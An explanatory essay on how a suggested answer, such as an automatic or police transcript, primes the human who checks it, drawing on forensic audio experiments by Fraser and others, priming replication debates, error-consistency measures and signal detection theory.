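# How a model's suggested answer primes the human who is supposed to verify it

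## What is priming, and what does it mean to check an answer independently?

Police forces in England and Wales are exploring automatic speech recognition (ASR), software that turns recorded speech into text, for material such as emergency calls and body-worn video. The software makes mistakes, so a person has to read the transcript while listening to the recording and correct any errors. *Written evidence (POL0002)*, which Harrington submitted to a House of Lords committee, describes a University of York experiment that set people this task. When the software transcribed "But yeah, no" as "Yeah I know", which turns a denial into an acknowledgement, only 40% of participants corrected it.

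These people had the audio, and their whole job was to find errors. But they read a suggested answer before they had made a cold judgment, which is a judgment made from the evidence before any answer has been suggested. Here the suggested answer was a transcript, but in other tasks it might be a label, a score or a conclusion. People do much of their checking of AI output in this order, though the work involved varies a good deal.

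Correcting a draft, as in the York experiment, means noticing and repairing unmarked errors, which can look correct. In *Automatic transcription in policing contexts*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley ran automatic speech recognition on interviews with 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester. About a third of the wrongly transcribed words changed the meaning but still made sense.

Grading or labelling means judging an answer that a model has already given. These judgments often become training data or test scores, so they are useful only if they add something the model's output did not contain. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of people checking AI-made annotations of emission tables, annotators corrected less when they had to supply the right value for each entry they marked as wrong. The problem is even harder in scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people judge AI systems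 that know more than they do. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) think it plausible that judges in real use will see the model's output before or during their evaluation, and that they will assume the model is competent, since otherwise nobody would be paying them to evaluate it.

People also check the work of AI agents, accepting or rejecting the result after an agent carries out a task in many steps, such as changing a program. The checker usually has no other version to compare the result with, and may have little to go on besides the agent's own summary. To reject it with any confidence, they have to work out what a correct result would look like, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save them.

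### Four ways to leave the error in

Priming, as used here, is a change in how a person perceives or judges evidence because something suggested a particular reading of it beforehand. For example, a checker reads "Yeah I know" in a transcript, plays the clip, and hears those words. The checker is reporting what the clip sounded like to them, not being lazy or deferential. Fraser and Kinoshita found in *Injustice arising from the unnoticed power of priming* (2021) that inaccurate transcripts prime listeners in this way without their realising it. The definition of priming leaves open whether the suggestion alters sensitivity (how well the listener can tell the suggested phrase from an alternative) or only response bias (how readily they say yes to the suggested phrase).

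Anchoring is the pull of a judgment towards a value or answer seen first. An anchored checker notices that something is wrong, restores the missing "But", and settles on "But yeah, I know", because they started from the draft and did not move far enough away from it. This can happen even if the draft did not change how the clip sounded to them.

With numbers, anchoring is easy to measure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate in view. A common measure from research on advice-taking, which they discuss, is

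weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate).

An expert who first said 20%, saw 40% from the AI and ended on 30% would score 0.5. The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so Rosbach and colleagues fitted a regression instead, and the AI's figure carried nearly as much weight as the expert's own first estimate. They note that giving half the weight to well-meant advice is generally reasonable, provided the advice is independent of one's own estimate.

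Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and give too little weight to evidence against it. Here the checker does hear something like "no" at the end of the clip, but leaves the line alone because the software is usually right. The checker might also not play the clip at all. If a trainee had typed the same words, the checker might have listened again. Rosbach and colleagues counted the cases in which an expert who had been right alone switched to a wrong AI figure, and put the rate at about 7%.

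Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes, whether or not the belief came from a machine. A detective who thinks the speaker is guilty reads "Yeah I know", finds that it fits that belief, and looks for the next admission. Harrington reports a case from Richard Rhodes, a forensic speech expert, in which police believed that a recording captured people discussing drug weights. Rhodes's independent transcript showed that they were talking about how much they could lift in the gym.

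A single uncorrected line is compatible with any of these, and probably with several at once, so researchers cannot tell them apart by counting missed errors. To separate them, an experiment has to vary the conditions of checking. Hiding that a machine wrote the draft should reduce automation bias, but there is no obvious reason it would reduce priming. If the checker writes down what they hear before seeing the draft, the draft cannot have primed that first hearing, though anchoring or automation bias may still lead them to revise what they wrote. The definitions are also partly a matter of convention. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on machine advice as one facet of automation bias, and define confirmation bias separately as selective processing of information. The distinctions matter most for choosing remedies. A warning that the software makes mistakes might well reduce automation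 bias, but it is unlikely to change what a clip sounds like to the checker.

### The priming research that failed to replicate

People who followed psychology's replication crisis have reason to be wary of the word "priming". The best-known priming study that failed to replicate is a 1996 paper by the psychologist John Bargh and two colleagues. They had students unscramble sentences, some containing words related to old age, and then timed them walking down a corridor. Students who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly. Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026) puts the difference at 1.04 and 0.79 standard deviations in two experiments with 30 participants each, which is very large for the effect of a handful of words. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated the study with more people and objective timing, and did not find the effect.

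The replication record for this paper is a little more mixed than its reputation suggests. FORRT's *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists two attempts, both of which failed. Replication Index lists more, including a clear success in 2011. Its pooled estimate of the effect, based on studies available by 2012 and corrected for publication bias, is 0.42 standard deviations, with an interval that just includes zero.

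Bargh's study is an example of social priming, the claim that incidental exposure to a cue changes people's later thoughts, attitudes or behaviour. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 such findings. Of the 18 attempts by teams that included an author of the original paper, 12 succeeded. None of the 52 attempts by independent teams succeeded, and their average effect was 0.002 standard deviations. The replications averaged 434 participants against 63 in the originals, so small samples do not explain the failures. Scientific American's *What's Next for Psychology's Embattled Field of Social Priming* also reports that students primed with the idea of money behaved no differently on a puzzle task.

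However, a large 2023 meta-analysis by Dai and colleagues concluded that priming of behaviour is real and survives statistical correction for publication bias. Mac Giolla and colleagues reply that no correction is reliable when the underlying literature is badly skewed. According to Replication Index, the preregistered studies in the meta-analysis showed an average effect of 0.02. The sceptics seem to have the stronger case.

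Other kinds of priming have held up well. In semantic priming, people recognise a word faster after a related one, for example "cat" after "dog" rather than after "bus". Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages*, tested 25,163 people and found the effect in all 19 languages they analysed. On average, people recognised a word about 31 milliseconds faster after a related one.

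Perceptual priming, where prior knowledge changes how a stimulus seems, is closer to the transcript case. Sohoglu, Peelle and colleagues (2013), in *Top-Down Influences of Written Text on Perceived Clarity of Degraded Speech*, played artificially degraded words to 19 listeners, who rated how clear each one was. A matching written word made the speech seem clearer, and the effect was stronger when the word appeared before the sound than after it. This replicated several earlier studies. Dykstra, Grier and colleagues (2026), in *Orthographic primes are (nearly) as effective as acoustic ones*, reported that written text clarifies degraded speech almost as well as an acoustic prime.

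Social priming is supposed to link a suggestion to distantly related behaviour, such as words about age changing how fast someone walks. A checker's draft is a candidate answer to the question the checker is trying to settle, so the failures of social priming are weak evidence about the draft's effect. The successful priming experiments don't settle whether a wrong draft would mislead a checker either. Recognising a word 31 milliseconds sooner doesn't show that people would mishear it, and the text that made speech clearer for Sohoglu's listeners was correct, while a mismatching word made the speech seem less clear. Separate experiments are needed to test whether a wrong but plausible transcript can make people hear words that aren't in a recording.

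One part of the Doyen study, its second experiment, does bear on people who check answers. The team led some experimenters to expect slow walking and others to expect fast walking. The old-age words slowed people down only when the experimenter expected slow walking. The experimenters' stopwatch readings followed their expectations even more closely than the objective timings did, so some of the apparent effect came from the people doing the measuring.

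### What makes a judgment independent

Here, a checker's judgment is independent if seeing a wrong suggested answer doesn't make the checker more likely to err. For items where the suggested answer is wrong, *q*(cold) is the probability that the checker errs without having seen it, and *q*(seen) is the probability that the checker errs after seeing it. The judgment is independent if *q*(seen) is no greater than *q*(cold).

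It is tempting to use agreement as evidence here, in one direction or the other: a checker who nearly always agrees with the machine must be a rubber stamp, or else the agreement must confirm the answer. Neither follows. Two competent judges agree often simply because both track the truth. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, give the arithmetic, which they take from earlier work on image classifiers. If two judges have accuracies *a* and *b* and err independently, the expected share of items on which both are right or both are wrong is

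*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

For two judges who are each 90% accurate that comes to 82%, without either having influenced the other.

As an invented example, suppose a machine transcribes 1,000 clips. The only question in each is whether the speaker said "no" or "know", so any two wrong answers about the same clip match. The machine is right on 900 clips. One checker listens without seeing the transcript, another reads it before listening, and each is also right on 900.

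| | Listens cold | Reads the transcript first |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right, checker right | 810 | 860 |
| Machine right, checker wrong | 90 | 40 |
| Machine wrong, checker right | 90 | 40 |
| Machine wrong, checker wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Checker's accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement with the machine | 82% | 92% |
| Share of machine errors missed | 10% | 60% |

The two checkers are equally accurate, and a manager who looked at agreement with the machine might prefer the one who reads first. Yet that checker lets through six times as many of the machine's errors. Goel and colleagues describe a measure that reflects this difference, called error consistency. It divides the agreement beyond what chance predicts by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. It is 0 for the checker who listens without reading first and (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.56, for the one who reads first.

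Reading first did help on the clips where the machine was right, with 40 errors instead of 90. Overall accuracy can therefore hide the damage on the clips where the machine was wrong, so it makes sense to look at errors separately for the two kinds of case. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) does this for panels of AI judges and finds that the correlation between two judges' errors can differ between good cases and bad ones. For a human approval, the corresponding quantity is a likelihood ratio, which compares the probability of approval when the suggested answer is right with the probability when it is wrong.

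Errors can also coincide without anyone seeing anyone else's answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, and finds that models make the same mistakes, particularly if they are individually accurate or come from the same developer. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents in a triage system were each wrong on just under 20% of cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of cases, but both were wrong on 13.4%.

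A human checker and a machine can make the same mistakes even when the checker hasn't seen the machine's answer. Static that makes the software mishear a word may make a listener mishear it too. This is why independence is defined relative to the judgment the checker would make without seeing the answer, rather than the overlap in errors expected by chance. If a listener who hasn't read the transcript would miss 30 of the machine's 100 errors because the clips are bad, and a listener who reads it first misses 60, then seeing the transcript accounts for 30 of those 60 misses and the recording for the rest.

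The same applies to the York result. Of the people who checked "Yeah I know", 60% left it in, but Harrington reports no comparison group that transcribed the phrase without seeing a transcript first, and some of those people might have misheard it anyway. The transcript's effect was therefore at most 60%, and measuring it would require an experiment in which some listeners hear the recording before they see any words.

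## What happened when listeners were shown a wrong transcript?

Researchers have shown listeners wrong transcripts of forensic audio, which is recorded speech used as legal evidence. Helen Fraser, an Australian phonetician (a scientist who studies speech sounds), ran many of these experiments with collaborators. They mostly used real murder-case recordings that hardly anyone can follow without a transcript.

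### How a police transcript reaches a jury

Police make covert recordings by intercepting phone calls or hiding microphones. They have little control over where people stand or over background noise, so the sound is often poor. In *Acoustic injustice*, Fraser and Loakes (2020) trace the current Australian practice to *Butera v DPP*, a 1987 High Court decision that allows jurors to have a transcript to help them make out what the speakers say.

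A detective on the case usually writes the transcript. Courts treat the detective as an "ad hoc expert", someone who has gained specialised knowledge of one recording by listening to it many times. This rule rests on the principle that understanding spoken English takes only common knowledge, so courts expect jurors to understand a recorded confession without the kind of specialist they would need to interpret DNA.

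Judges and lawyers know that detectives make mistakes, and they rely on several checks. The defence is supposed to compare the transcript with the recording and object to errors. If the two sides can't agree, the judge listens to the recording and can exclude a transcript that would mislead. Otherwise the jury may get two competing versions and choose between them. The judge also gives the "aide memoire instruction", which tells jurors to listen carefully and reach their own conclusion, using the transcript only as an aid. Because the transcript is officially an aid and not evidence, nobody has to examine it as they would an expert's opinion.

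Courts elsewhere also depend on transcripts. Giroux (2022), in *Confirmation Bias for Degraded Forensic Audio Evidence*, cites a Canadian judge who called transcripts of poor recordings "valuable and necessary tools". The paper also cites an American trial in which the court projected the most incriminating excerpts on a screen while the recording played.

Detectives can often make out more of a recording than other people can. Fraser, in *Forensic Transcription*, attributes this to their knowledge of the case, not to how many times they have listened. Correct background knowledge can help someone hear correctly, but a mistaken theory can make them mishear just as confidently. In the late 1990s, a defence team asked Fraser to review a police transcript in which the word "heroin" appeared several times. Fraser found no phonetic evidence for the word in any of those places.

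### The David Bain call

In 1994 David Bain phoned the emergency services in New Zealand to report that he had found his parents and siblings murdered in the family home. A jury convicted him a year later. As Fraser and Kinoshita recount, appeals led to a retrial in 2009. A police officer digitising the call for the retrial thought he heard "I shot the prick" in four seconds of heavy breathing. Nobody had noticed anything special about those four seconds at the first trial.

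The prosecution wanted to play the call to the new jury with the phrase in the transcript. Phonetics experts on both sides agreed that the officer had misheard, though they disagreed about what, if anything, the breathing contained. Some worried that jurors who read the phrase would hear it. After long legal argument, the court removed the four seconds from the recording, and the jury found Bain not guilty.

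Fraser, Stevenson and Marks (2011), in *Interpretation of a Crisis Call*, used the same call to explore what might have happened if the jury had seen the phrase. They gave 190 volunteers evidence about the case in stages and asked at each stage what they heard. Partway through, they randomly split the volunteers into two groups and showed only one the suggestion "I shot the prick". Virtually nobody in either group had heard it unprompted. Fraser's summary for the volunteers, also titled *Interpretation of a Crisis Call* (2011), reports that about 30% of those who read the suggestion then heard it. At the end, everyone learned that the experts had rejected the phrase, but about half of that 30% still heard it.

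The other group first saw the phrase at this last stage, when they read that all the experts had rejected it. Even so, 14% of them heard it, nearly the same as the figure of about 15% who still heard it in the group that had earlier read it as a serious suggestion. A correction that repeats the wrong words can apparently lead people to hear words they would never have thought of themselves.

People who heard the phrase were also more likely to judge the caller guilty, even though they had just read that the real jury acquitted him. It's hard to say which caused which. Volunteers who said at the start that they didn't trust the caller also tended to find him guilty, so distrust might explain some of the link.

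### The "pact" recording

The Bain jury never saw the disputed phrase, but a similar one reached the jury in the Australian case *R v Clark*. A man had murdered his grandfather and then confessed to his father, who admitted he had not told the police. That made the father an accessory after the fact. But police had hidden a recorder in the family's home, and a detective's transcript had the father saying "at the start we made a pact". The prosecution argued that father and son had planned the murder together, which would make the father equally guilty. The jury convicted him, and he got thirty years in prison, ten more than his son.

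According to Fraser, this phrase was the only direct evidence of any pact. By the time the defence consulted Fraser in 2011, the father had used up his appeals. Fraser concluded that the phrase was wrong and implausible, because neither the individual sounds nor the rhythm and intonation of the whispered speech supported it.

*The power and persistence of contextual priming* (Fraser and Stevenson, 2014) reports two experiments on the phrase. In both, people heard an excerpt first without a transcript and then with suggested and alternative transcripts. In one experiment, they knew nothing about the case. None heard anything like the phrase on their own, and suggesting it had a weak but statistically significant effect. In the other, people were first given a background story similar to the real trial, including the question the recording was meant to settle, and a majority accepted the phrase.

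Many of these people then relied on the phrase in their verdict on the speaker. They found the phrase believable because of the story, and it then seemed to confirm that story. Jurors who reason like this count the same evidence twice, probably without noticing.

For a later experiment, described in *‘Assisting’ listeners to hear words that aren’t there*, Fraser (2017) made up the phrase "Adelaide bank account". Some syllables elsewhere in the "pact" recording vaguely suggested it to some listeners, though nobody had claimed that the speaker said it. Fraser asked 76 native English speakers to listen to one minute of the recording and type what they heard in each 15-second section. In the third section, 93% heard the word "money", but they agreed on little else, and one person typed "money barbeque garden shed".

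The survey software then randomly assigned each person one of the two phrases and asked them to find it in the recording. Of the 37 people looking for "Adelaide bank account", 25 said they definitely heard it in the expected place and 12 said they thought they did (100% in total). Only one of the 76 participants (1%) had written that phrase unprompted. Of the 39 people looking for "at the start we made a pact", six said they definitely heard it there and five said they thought they did (28% in total). Nobody had written that phrase unprompted.

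The share of listeners who definitely heard the "pact" phrase or thought they did appears to be 28%, though the paper's discussion gives 31%. A chart shows 15% who definitely heard it and 16% who thought they did, but the second group was five people out of 39, or 13%. The paper's results and the Research Hub for Language in Forensic Evidence's *Research report* also give 13%. The chart may have used the wrong total, since five is 16% of the 31 people who went on to the next task.

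The jump from 1% to 100% somewhat overstates the effect, because it compares two different tasks. Saying that you can find a phrase is easier than coming up with it yourself. A fairer comparison uses the optional second transcription that most participants did at the end. Of the 30 people who had looked for "Adelaide bank account" and did this task, 24 (80%) wrote the full phrase. Of the 31 who had looked for the "pact" phrase and had never seen the words "Adelaide bank account", four (13%) wrote them. The York experiment with "Yeah I know" lacked a comparison group like this second one. The difference between the groups suggests that about 67 of the 80 percentage points came from the suggestion, and the rest from the recording and from listening again. For the "pact" phrase, 23% of those who had looked for it wrote it, and nobody in the other group did.

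The invented phrase was much more persuasive than the one that had helped to convict a man, probably because it fitted the sound better. A quarter of participants had written "bank account" in that place before anyone suggested it. The "pact" phrase fitted the sound much less well, and in the 2014 experiments it persuaded most people only when a story made it seem likely. So a wrong answer has more influence when the sound or people's beliefs about the case make it plausible, and plausible errors are already the hardest to spot when checking a transcript.

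Everyone could hear "Adelaide bank account", which Fraser thinks is little proof that the speaker said it. The phrase doesn't account for other syllables before, between and after the ones that suggest it, and 23 of the 24 people who wrote it put no words around it. Fraser compares this to toy Minions that played recorded nonsense, which some parents heard as a string of swear words. Fraser concludes that nobody knows what the speaker said.

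The suggestion also affected how people heard the rest of the recording. When participants first listened, unprompted, only 3% wrote "bank" in their transcription of the first 15 seconds. In the second transcription, 37% of those who had looked for "Adelaide bank account" wrote it there. Several said they could hear more now that they knew what the recording was about.

Something similar may have happened to the detective. The trial involved money, banks and a connection with Adelaide, so "Adelaide bank account" would have been useful to the prosecution, but the detective didn't hear it and transcribed part of the same passage as another reference to the pact.

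Fraser recruited the participants through email lists and personal connections, and anyone who gave up on the first transcription dropped out of the sample. Fraser points out that the participants were better placed than jurors to resist a wrong suggestion, because they first heard the recording without any help, could replay it as often as they liked and knew nothing about the case. But asking people to find a phrase implies that it is there. The effect in a courtroom could be larger or smaller, though the 2014 result with the background story suggests larger.

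### What happens when people get a second suggestion

In 2021 Fraser and Kinoshita tested how people respond to two rival readings of the same sound, as jurors must when they are given two versions of a disputed transcript. They played 15 seconds of the Bain call to 50 students at the Australian National University, most of them from an introductory course in forensic linguistics. The students saw an accurate transcript of the speech before and after the breathing, and said whether they heard any words in the breathing, what the words were and how confident they felt.

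The students then listened twice more, once with the suggestion "I shot the prick" and once with "I can't breathe", which some experts had tentatively proposed at the retrial. Half the students got the suggestions in one order and half in the other. "I can't breathe" fits the sound better, and about a third of the students heard it unprompted, but it may well be wrong too.

No student heard "I shot the prick" unprompted. Once it was suggested, about half accepted it, regardless of the order in which the phrases were suggested. Among the students who got "I can't breathe" first, 84% had confidently accepted that phrase moments earlier. Only one student out of 50 heard "I can't breathe" at all three steps.

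Nearly all the students who accepted "I shot the prick" as their first suggestion were confident about it. Many of them had just been confident that they heard something else, or no words at all, and all but one changed their minds again when they saw the next suggestion. Nobody knows what words, if any, are on the recording, but a student who is sure of one phrase and then sure of another has been confident and wrong at least once. This doesn't show that confidence is always worthless, because measuring how well it tracks accuracy would require recordings with known words. But the legal checks depend on lawyers and judges feeling sure of what they hear, and the students felt sure of incompatible things within a few minutes.

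Fraser and Kinoshita also found signs that a bad suggestion makes listeners less likely to accept a better one later. In the group that saw "I shot the prick" first, 36% had heard "I can't breathe" unprompted, but only 16% stuck with it after the bad suggestion. When this group then saw "I can't breathe" as a suggestion, 68% accepted it, compared with 84% in the group that saw it first.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they look. With 25 students in each group, 84% and 68% are 21 and 17 people, so the gap could easily be chance. The fall from 36% to 16% is partly due to the questions, because a student who said yes to "I shot the prick" could not also report hearing "I can't breathe". The 2011 experiment is more convincing on this point because, according to Fraser and Kinoshita, it showed a similar distraction even among people who had rejected the wrong phrase.

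The wording of the suggestions matters too. Students read that "some people think they hear" the phrase, and then judged whether the caller might have said it. A cautious person who heard only breathing could still say yes, so we can't tell from this experiment how much of the change is in what people hear and how much is in what they are willing to report.

At the start, 19 of the 50 students (38%) said the gap contained no words, and many of them were confident. Seven still said so after one suggestion, and six after two. This could be a serious problem in a trial, because "there are no words here" is sometimes the right answer, and people seem to give it up quickly once they have something to read.

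### Hearing words in what was probably typing

A 2016 documentary about the unsolved murder of JonBenét Ramsey, a six-year-old American girl, is a more extreme case. The film-makers said they had "enhanced" some noises at the end of an emergency call to reveal four spoken phrases. Fraser thinks the noises were probably the call handler typing. In an experiment Fraser described in The Conversation, 78 people heard either the film's original or enhanced audio. None heard anything like the four phrases, and most didn't hear speech at all.

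Fraser then showed them the film's transcript, and nearly half agreed that they could hear at least one of the phrases. Those who heard the enhanced version were more likely to accept more of the phrases, and with more confidence (63% versus 24%). The enhancement had not revealed any words before they saw the transcript, but it evidently made the wrong transcript easier to believe.

Clements followed up this study in a student project, *Research Report*, in which 182 people listened only to the enhanced audio. Clements had first analysed the audio and found hardly any identifiable speech sounds. Ten participants had some opinion about what the words might be, and no two wrote the same thing. When Clements suggested the film's phrases, 70% of those who saw them heard "Help me Jesus", 67% heard "We're not speaking to you" and 58% heard "What did you find?".

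Other participants got phrases that Clements had made up, and these had a weaker effect. Clements thinks this may be because the invented phrases copied the individual sounds of the film's phrases but not their rhythm and melody. If so, it is another sign that a suggestion has to fit the recording to some degree.

Clements then played the same audio again, telling half the participants that it was an enhanced version and simply inviting the other half to listen again. More people in both groups accepted the wrong phrases this time, and the increase was larger in the second group. Yet replaying a recording is the obvious way to check a doubtful transcript, and it is what makes a detective an ad hoc expert.

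Participants with some training in linguistics were just as susceptible as the others, and on average they were more confident when they accepted the wrong phrases.

### Recordings whose words are known

All these experiments come from Fraser, Fraser's co-authors and a student supervised by one of them. None of the recordings has an undisputed transcript. The case against "I shot the prick" is good, because experts on both sides of a murder trial rejected it. The case against the "pact" phrase rests mainly on Fraser's own analysis. A speaker may still have said a phrase that nobody hears unprompted, since people also miss plenty of real words in bad recordings without a prompt.

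Other researchers avoid this problem by recording harmless sentences themselves and then degrading the sound. Lange, Thomas and colleagues (2010) did this in two experiments, reported in *Contextual Biases in the Interpretation of Auditory Evidence*. In one, as Giroux describes it, people who were told the speakers were criminal suspects were more likely to hear "I never meant to charm her" as "I never meant to harm her" than people who thought the speakers were job candidates. In the other, people who read transcripts with incriminating errors made more incriminating mistakes than people who read accurate transcripts or none.

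Lange and colleagues also found that people who had a transcript misjudged how good the recording was. They call this a curse of knowledge, meaning someone who knows the words can't easily tell how the recording would sound to someone who doesn't. Giroux describes related experiments in which people heard a clear version of a word, then a degraded version, and overestimated how many of their peers could identify the degraded one without help. A judge who reads the transcript before deciding whether a recording is clear enough for a jury could easily make the same mistake.

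Giroux ran a larger study of the same type. Male speakers recorded innocent sentences such as "Next thing I knew, there was mud everywhere", which a suspicious listener might hear as "blood everywhere". The 458 participants each heard 42 such sentences, some clear and some degraded, and typed what they heard. One group knew nothing about the recordings, and another believed they were wiretaps of criminal suspects. The remaining participants read a wrong, incriminating transcript just before each clip. Giroux told them their job was to verify the transcripts by listening, which put them in a situation close to a checker's. The table gives the average share of sentences that each group transcribed in an incriminating way.

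| | Clear | Slightly degraded | Moderately degraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 5% | 19% | 15% |
| Told the speakers were criminal suspects | 12% | 29% | 27% |
| Read a wrong transcript before each clip | 22% | 44% | 57% |

Compared with no information, the transcript added 17 percentage points on clear recordings and 42 points on moderately degraded ones. This is consistent with people relying more on a suggestion when the recording is harder to hear.

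The result for clear recordings is more surprising, because most people given no information got those sentences right or made harmless mistakes. Some of those given transcripts may have typed what they had read without listening properly. Giroux worded the instructions to prevent this, but most participants were paid online workers, and probably at least some of them did it anyway. In the terms used earlier, that part of the effect would be closer to automation bias than to priming, even though no machine was involved.

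This study supports the basic result without relying on Fraser's recordings or on anyone's opinion about what they contain. Fraser's recordings are still useful because, unlike a filtered studio sentence, they are typical of what juries hear.

### Why the legal checks fail

Nearly all checks on police transcripts depend on someone listening to the recording after reading the words they are supposed to check. The defence lawyers and the judge read the detective's version and then listen for errors. In the "pact" case, the defence objected to the transcript but had no more plausible version to offer. That is a lot to ask when the recording is so unclear that a listener may not be able to tell what was said.

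None of these experiments tested judges. Fraser and Kinoshita argue that there is no reason to expect judges to resist a wrong transcript better than the students did, and the results for linguistically trained people in Clements's study weakly support this. Judges have practice in setting evidence aside, so they would be worth testing directly. But they also know the story of the case, and knowing the story made a large difference in the 2014 experiments.

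Offering the jury an alternative transcript may help a little, but about half of the students who had just accepted a better phrase then accepted "I shot the prick" as well. If an expert shows that a police transcript is wrong, the jury may have to choose between it and the expert's version, and Fraser says that courts routinely favour the police one. Experts can be primed too, because they have read the disputed phrase before they listen. This is one reason Fraser wants independent transcribers to produce the transcript from the start.

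Judges may instruct jurors to use the transcript only as an aid. Fraser, Stevenson and Marks thought such a caution was unlikely to overcome the effect. Giroux tested the Canadian model instructions for recordings and transcripts, and found that they did help at first. People who got the instructions and interpreted the recordings straight after reading the wrong transcripts made fewer incriminating mistakes than people who got no instructions. When a week passed between the transcripts and the recordings, the instructions made no difference. Jurors in a long trial may well go back to a recording days after they first read the transcript.

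Fraser wrote a detailed report to support an application to review the father's conviction in the "pact" case, but the application failed. According to Fraser, the reply explained that the trial had met all the legal requirements and didn't address the phonetic evidence. The judge had asked for the defence's views, listened to the recording in person, told the jury that the recording was the evidence, and confirmed that the detective had listened to it many times. The reply's reasoning was that Fraser's analysis would at best have given the jurors one more opinion, when they were already free to decide for themselves what they heard.

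Fraser accepted that the court had followed every step and concluded that the steps themselves were at fault. In 2017 Australia's four national linguistics associations asked the country's chief justices to review the rules. Two years later a working party of judges heard the linguists' arguments and agreed that their concerns were worth investigating.

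## Does the suggestion change what is heard, or only what is reported?

The students who accepted "I shot the prick" may have heard the breathing differently, or they may only have become more willing to say yes. Psychologists have disagreed about versions of this question since the 1940s, but some experiments narrow the possible answers.

### Hits, false alarms and sensitivity

Signal detection theory is a method for analysing yes-or-no judgments. To apply it to a transcript, an experimenter needs some clips that contain the suggested phrase and some that contain something else. Saying yes to a clip that contains the phrase is a hit, and saying yes to one that doesn't is a false alarm. The usual measure of sensitivity, called d′ ("d-prime"), is

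d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A listener who says yes equally often to both kinds of clip has a d′ of 0, however often that is. A common measure of response bias is

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)],

which is negative when the listener leans towards yes.

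Suppose a speaker says "know" in 100 unclear clips and "no" in another 100. A listener has to say whether each clip contains "know", once without a transcript and once with a transcript that reads "know" for every clip.

| | No transcript | Transcript reads "know" |
|---|---|---|
| Hits (says yes, speaker said "know") | 69 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| False alarms (says yes, speaker said "no") | 31 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
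| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1.0 | 1.0 − 0 = 1.0 |
| Response bias, c | 0 | −0.5 |
| Correct answers overall | 138 of 200 | 134 of 200 |

The transcript changed 34 answers to yes but did not affect how well the listener could tell the two words apart. Overall accuracy barely changed, but the listener approved 50 wrong transcripts instead of 31.

The disputed courtroom recordings can't provide numbers like these, because measuring sensitivity requires recordings in which the suggestion is sometimes right. Each suggested phrase was probably absent from its courtroom recording, so accepting it could only produce a false alarm.

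### Print that makes noise sound like speech

Frost, Repp and Katz (1988), in *Can speech perception be influenced by simultaneous presentation of print?*, played people noise and asked whether there was speech in it. On some trials the noise covered a spoken word, and on others there was only noise. As they listened, people saw the matching word in print, a different word with a similar structure, or a neutral row of Xs.

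The noise was unusual because its loudness rose and fell exactly as the spoken word's did. Crump (2023), in *Testing out creating speech in noise stimuli*, describes making it by randomly flipping the sign of each sample in a digital recording of the word. This keeps the word's loudness pattern and destroys nearly everything else.

People felt they heard the word much more clearly when they saw it in print. Matching print strongly biased them towards saying that speech was there, apparently because it made the noise itself sound more like speech, but it did not make them better at detecting real speech. They did respond faster when they correctly detected speech, which Frost and colleagues thought might reflect some unconscious help.

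The effect vanished when the researchers used plain white noise, which has no speech-like loudness pattern. If seeing a word had just made people readier to say yes, the effect should have appeared with white noise too, because they saw the same kinds of words. The printed words seem to have had an effect only when something in the sound could match them.

The effect was also much weaker for made-up words. Frost (1991), in *Phonetic recoding of print*, repeated the experiment in Hebrew and found a strong bias for common and rare words but none for made-up ones. Frost concluded that readers retrieve the loudness pattern from memory, as part of what they know about how the word sounds, rather than assembling it from the letters.

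A partial match like this may also have helped people hear "Adelaide bank account". A wrong transcript doesn't need to fit the recording in detail, and a similar rhythm may make it much easier to hear.

### Why signal detection can't settle the question

The 1988 result doesn't prove that print affects only what people report, even though print changed bias and not sensitivity. Many researchers have made the same inference about other effects, and Witt, Taylor and colleagues explain why it is mistaken in *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases*.

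Witt and colleagues use the example of the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer if the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter if they point inwards. Hardly anyone doubts that this illusion changes how the lines look. They simulated observers who had to call lines of 5 cm and 7 cm "short" or "long". The simulated observers always said "long" when a line looked longer than 6 cm, so they had no response bias. The tails made every line look 13% longer or shorter. d′ stayed the same and c changed. When Witt and colleagues simulated a real response bias instead, they got similar results.

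c measures where a person's cut-off for saying yes lies relative to the two sets of experiences. In the "know" example, the listener might have lowered the cut-off by half a standard deviation, or the transcript might have made every clip sound more like "know" by the same amount while the cut-off stayed the same. Either change would produce exactly the figures in the table.

A change in d′ isn't conclusive either. Some psychologists found that seeing a related word first improved people's sensitivity in recognising printed words, and took this as evidence that meaning affects perception. Norris (1995), in *Signal detection theory and modularity*, simulated models in which the related word doesn't affect perception and only lowers how much evidence is needed to recognise the target. These models predicted the same gain in sensitivity. *Signal detection comparisons of phonemic and phonetic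 priming* found a similar problem with spoken primes, which led listeners to adopt a strategy that varied from trial to trial. That strategy changed both hits and false alarms, so it altered measured sensitivity even though part of the change was in bias.

Witt and colleagues allow one exception. If some trials contain nothing the suggestion could affect, a perceptual change will alter only the trials with a signal, so it will show up in d′. The noise-only trials in the 1988 experiment don't qualify, because their noise carried the word's loudness pattern. A checker with a wrong transcript usually has a bad recording of someone saying something else, which doesn't qualify either.

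### When the text comes too late

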